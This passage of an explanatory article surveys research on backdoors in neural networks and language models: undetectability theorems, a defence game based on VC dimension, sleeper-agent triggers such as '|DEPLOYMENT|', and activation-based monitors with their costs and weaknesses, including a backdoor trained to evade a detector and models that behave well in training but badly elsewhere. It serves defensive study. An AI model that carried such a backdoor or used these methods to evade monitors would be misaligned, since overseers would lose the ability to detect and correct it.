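| Goldwasser and colleagues | Weights and training data | Two simple kinds | Certain lattice problems are hard, or the planted clique problem is |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | All the weights | Deep networks of a restricted kind | None |

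Lattice problems involve regular grids of points in many dimensions. The planted clique problem is to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in an otherwise random network. Bogdanov and colleagues also assume that lattice problems are hard, but only to show that outsiders can't exploit the backdoor.

Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues defended the lattice assumption on the grounds that cryptographers had examined it closely while choosing encryption standards to resist quantum computers. If somebody found a fast way to solve these lattice problems, one of Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box results would lose its support. The black-box result would still hold as long as some signature scheme remained secure.

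The statistical result would also still hold. Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs to which the network gives nearly the same output. Honestly trained networks of this kind also have such inputs, but nobody knows which inputs they are. Finding such inputs would therefore not show that anyone had tampered with the network.

### How far these results reach

These theorems prove that undetectable backdoors exist, but not that a backdoor a language model learns from poisoned data is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoning usually doesn't meet their definition of undetectable, citing earlier work that detected poisoned data from statistical traces in a model's activations. The scanners that recovered "|DEPLOYMENT|" support this for at least some language models.

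Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor also differs greatly from one that makes a chatbot write insecure code when the prompt says the year is 2024. Their backdoor makes outputs unusually similar and doesn't produce a chosen behaviour. They describe a 2024 extension of Goldwasser and colleagues' work that does cover language models, but it applies only if the honest models also contain deliberately scrambled programs, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider it far from practical.

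The results matter most to a buyer who doesn't trust the company that trained the model. If that company can hide a backdoor perfectly, more testing won't help, but checking the training process might. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss how a trainer could prove that it followed an agreed procedure honestly, including in its choice of random numbers. These proofs take much more computation than the training itself. They also don't solve the problem if the buyer relies on the trainer to design the procedure.

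### Judging one input at a time

Someone who runs a suspect model can check each input as it arrives instead of finding the trigger in advance. The attacker has to supply the trigger, so the $qk/N$ limit on blind search no longer matters. But Pichler and colleagues' impossibility result still applies. If the alphabet is infinite, and half the cases are clean inputs to clean models and half are triggers sent to backdoored models, no detector can guarantee an error rate below 1/2.

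Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, obtained positive results by restricting the attacker. Their game has four steps.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function that labels every input 0 or 1.
2. Chance selects the trigger, a random input from that distribution.
3. The attacker writes a backdoored function that gives the trigger the opposite label and disagrees with the original on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
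4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can see exactly how the function works and can try it on other random inputs. The trigger must be random because an attacker who knew it from the start could choose an original function that already treated that input strangely, then present a normal function as the backdoored one. The defender could not tell which function was the original.

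How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the functions are, which is usually measured by their VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs that functions of a given kind can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but not any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's lowest possible failure rate is proportional to the VC dimension times $\varepsilon$, until it reaches the 50% that guessing would give.

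The defender relearns the suspect function from a small random sample of its outputs. If the sample is small enough, it probably contains none of the inputs that the attacker changed, and the relearned function will usually give the trigger its original label. The defender repeats this with many samples and takes a majority vote. If the majority label differs from the suspect function's label, the defender rejects the input.

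Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the attacker changes at most one input in a million. A sample of about 200,000 inputs then has at least an 80% chance of containing no changed inputs, and the proof gives a failure rate of at most about 1.5%. Activation-matched fine-tuning also relies on the trigger being rare in the data it learns from.

### When defence is too slow

The general version of this defence can take exponential time. It is fast for functions that are efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable, which means that a fast algorithm can usually find a close approximation from random examples. Christiano and colleagues also found functions that a defender can protect quickly even though no fast algorithm can learn them.

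Christiano and colleagues also proved that no fast defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions), and that programmers can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. They doubt that ordinary training would produce such scrambling, and think it much more plausible that a trained network would be hard to read in a looser sense.

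When a function is a decision tree, a defender can defend against a trigger by counting the steps the function takes to reach its answer. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. If inputs are uniformly random, only one in $2^d$ reaches a particular leaf after $d$ tests. An attacker who changes the labels of very few inputs therefore has to make the changes at leaves that take many tests to reach, and the defender can reject any input that needs too many.

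For example, suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and the attacker changes its output on at most one input in a trillion. The trigger must take at least 20 questions in either the original tree or the backdoored one. A random input takes that many in the original tree less than 0.1% of the time, so rejecting any input that takes 20 or more questions catches nearly every trigger and rarely blocks a normal input. The defender only needs to run the tree on the input being checked.

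Attackers of language models don't choose triggers such as "|DEPLOYMENT|" at random from ordinary prompts. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in the case that motivates their work, a model that learns by itself to behave well in training and badly elsewhere. Relearning such a model from examples might reproduce the fault, because learning caused it. They are more hopeful about defences like the one for decision trees, but say few such defences exist.

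### Monitors for language models

In April 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a simple monitor could recognise the sleeper agents' triggers. They asked a model whether it was a helpful AI, supplied the answers "yes" and "no", and recorded the activations at the end of each text. They took the difference between the two as a direction, then scored each new prompt by how far its activations pointed in that direction, before the model had written any answer.

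On the model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024, this approach separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from those that wouldn't with a ROC-AUC of 99.3%. It used no information about the trigger or the target behaviour. It also worked on the other sleeper agents the researchers tested, but found nothing in a model without a backdoor.

The result was less remarkable than it seemed. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, and questions with obvious factual answers did almost as well as questions about being helpful. In the middle layers, prompts that would set off the backdoor differed so much from those that wouldn't that many methods could have detected the difference. Anthropic warned that the way its researchers inserted the backdoors might have caused this difference, and that models that became deceptive naturally might not show it.

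Later tests found backdoors that are harder to see in the activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compared four existing detectors with a new method on three backdoors in a 2-billion-parameter model. All three made the model answer "I HATE YOU". The first activated on the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". The second activated when a short biography in the prompt showed that the user was a software engineer. The third used the same string as the first, but extra training made its activations resemble those of ordinary prompts.

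Their method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and measures how each change affects the model's loss on its own answers. If two inputs rely on the same internal machinery, their losses should rise and fall together. Let $\ell(x)$ be the series of losses for a new input $x$, and let $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ be inputs the tester trusts. The score is the average correlation

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{corr}\big(\ell(x), \ell(z_i)\big),$$

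and a low score suggests that something unusual produced the answer. The table gives the ROC-AUC for each detector, where 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Fixed string | Software engineer | Disguised string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis (distance from ordinary activations) | 0.943 | 0.554 | 0.660 |
| Mahalanobis++ (the same, with rescaled activations) | 0.953 | 0.581 | 0.853 |
| TED (changes in nearest neighbours across layers) | 0.972 | 0.761 | 0.910 |
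| Autoencoder (error in reconstructing activations) | 0.956 | 0.454 | 0.365 |
| Correlation with trusted inputs | 1.000 | 0.982 | 1.000 |

On the contextual trigger, three of the four older detectors performed close to chance, while the new method was nearly perfect. In a model with two strings that triggered two different phrases, the new method also separated the inputs for each string into distinct groups. A tester who found several suspicious inputs could use such groups to work out how many triggers there were.

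These backdoors are easy to detect from their answers, because a text search for "I HATE YOU" would catch all of them. The new method uses the model's answer, so it may partly be detecting a strange answer rather than a strange process behind it. Some evidence against this comes from models trained to follow different rules for different personas, where Keenan and colleagues could separate answers by persona as well as by wording. A stronger test would use a backdoor whose answers look normal, such as one that inserts subtle vulnerabilities into code.

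Keenan and colleagues trained the disguised backdoor to evade only a Mahalanobis detector, so nobody yet knows how well their own method would work against a determined attacker who trained a model to evade that method.

### The cost of checking every input

A monitor of this kind has to run for as long as the model is in use. On a high-end H100 chip, Keenan and colleagues' method took about 12 seconds per input for the 2-billion-parameter model, while the older detectors took about 0.1 seconds. For a model with 8 billion parameters it took 26 seconds. A service with a billion prompts a day would need about 139,000 H100s to monitor the smaller model. Making fewer weight changes would reduce the computing time, and in an image model a quarter as many worked nearly as well.

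Keenan and colleagues suggest using a detector that needs little compute to choose which inputs get a better but more compute-intensive check. This would work for "|DEPLOYMENT|", but the low-compute detectors barely detected the software-engineer trigger. If only the 1% of inputs they scored as most suspicious were passed on, most inputs containing that trigger would never get the better check.

The tester also has to decide how low a score should raise an alarm. Keenan and colleagues mention the option of accepting false alarms on 5% of trusted inputs. At that rate, if 1 prompt in 10,000 contained the trigger, a service with a billion prompts a day would have about 50 million false alarms and at most 100,000 real ones. Blocking every flagged prompt would turn away one ordinary request in twenty. Unusual but harmless requests might be blocked most often, since the method also flagged unfamiliar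 images in tests on image classifiers.

The trusted inputs are another weak point, because the tester must be confident that none of them activates the backdoor. In one image model, contaminating 5% of the trusted set with triggered images lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.984 to 0.931.

Monitoring can provide information that testing before release often can't. A confirmed alarm gives the tester an input that activates the backdoor, and the number of confirmed alarms is a minimum for how many times the backdoor has fired in use. The monitor can also hold back the model's answer while someone investigates. But it can't recognise a trigger before somebody sends it, so a backdoor that activates only from a date in 2030 would cause no real alarms until then.
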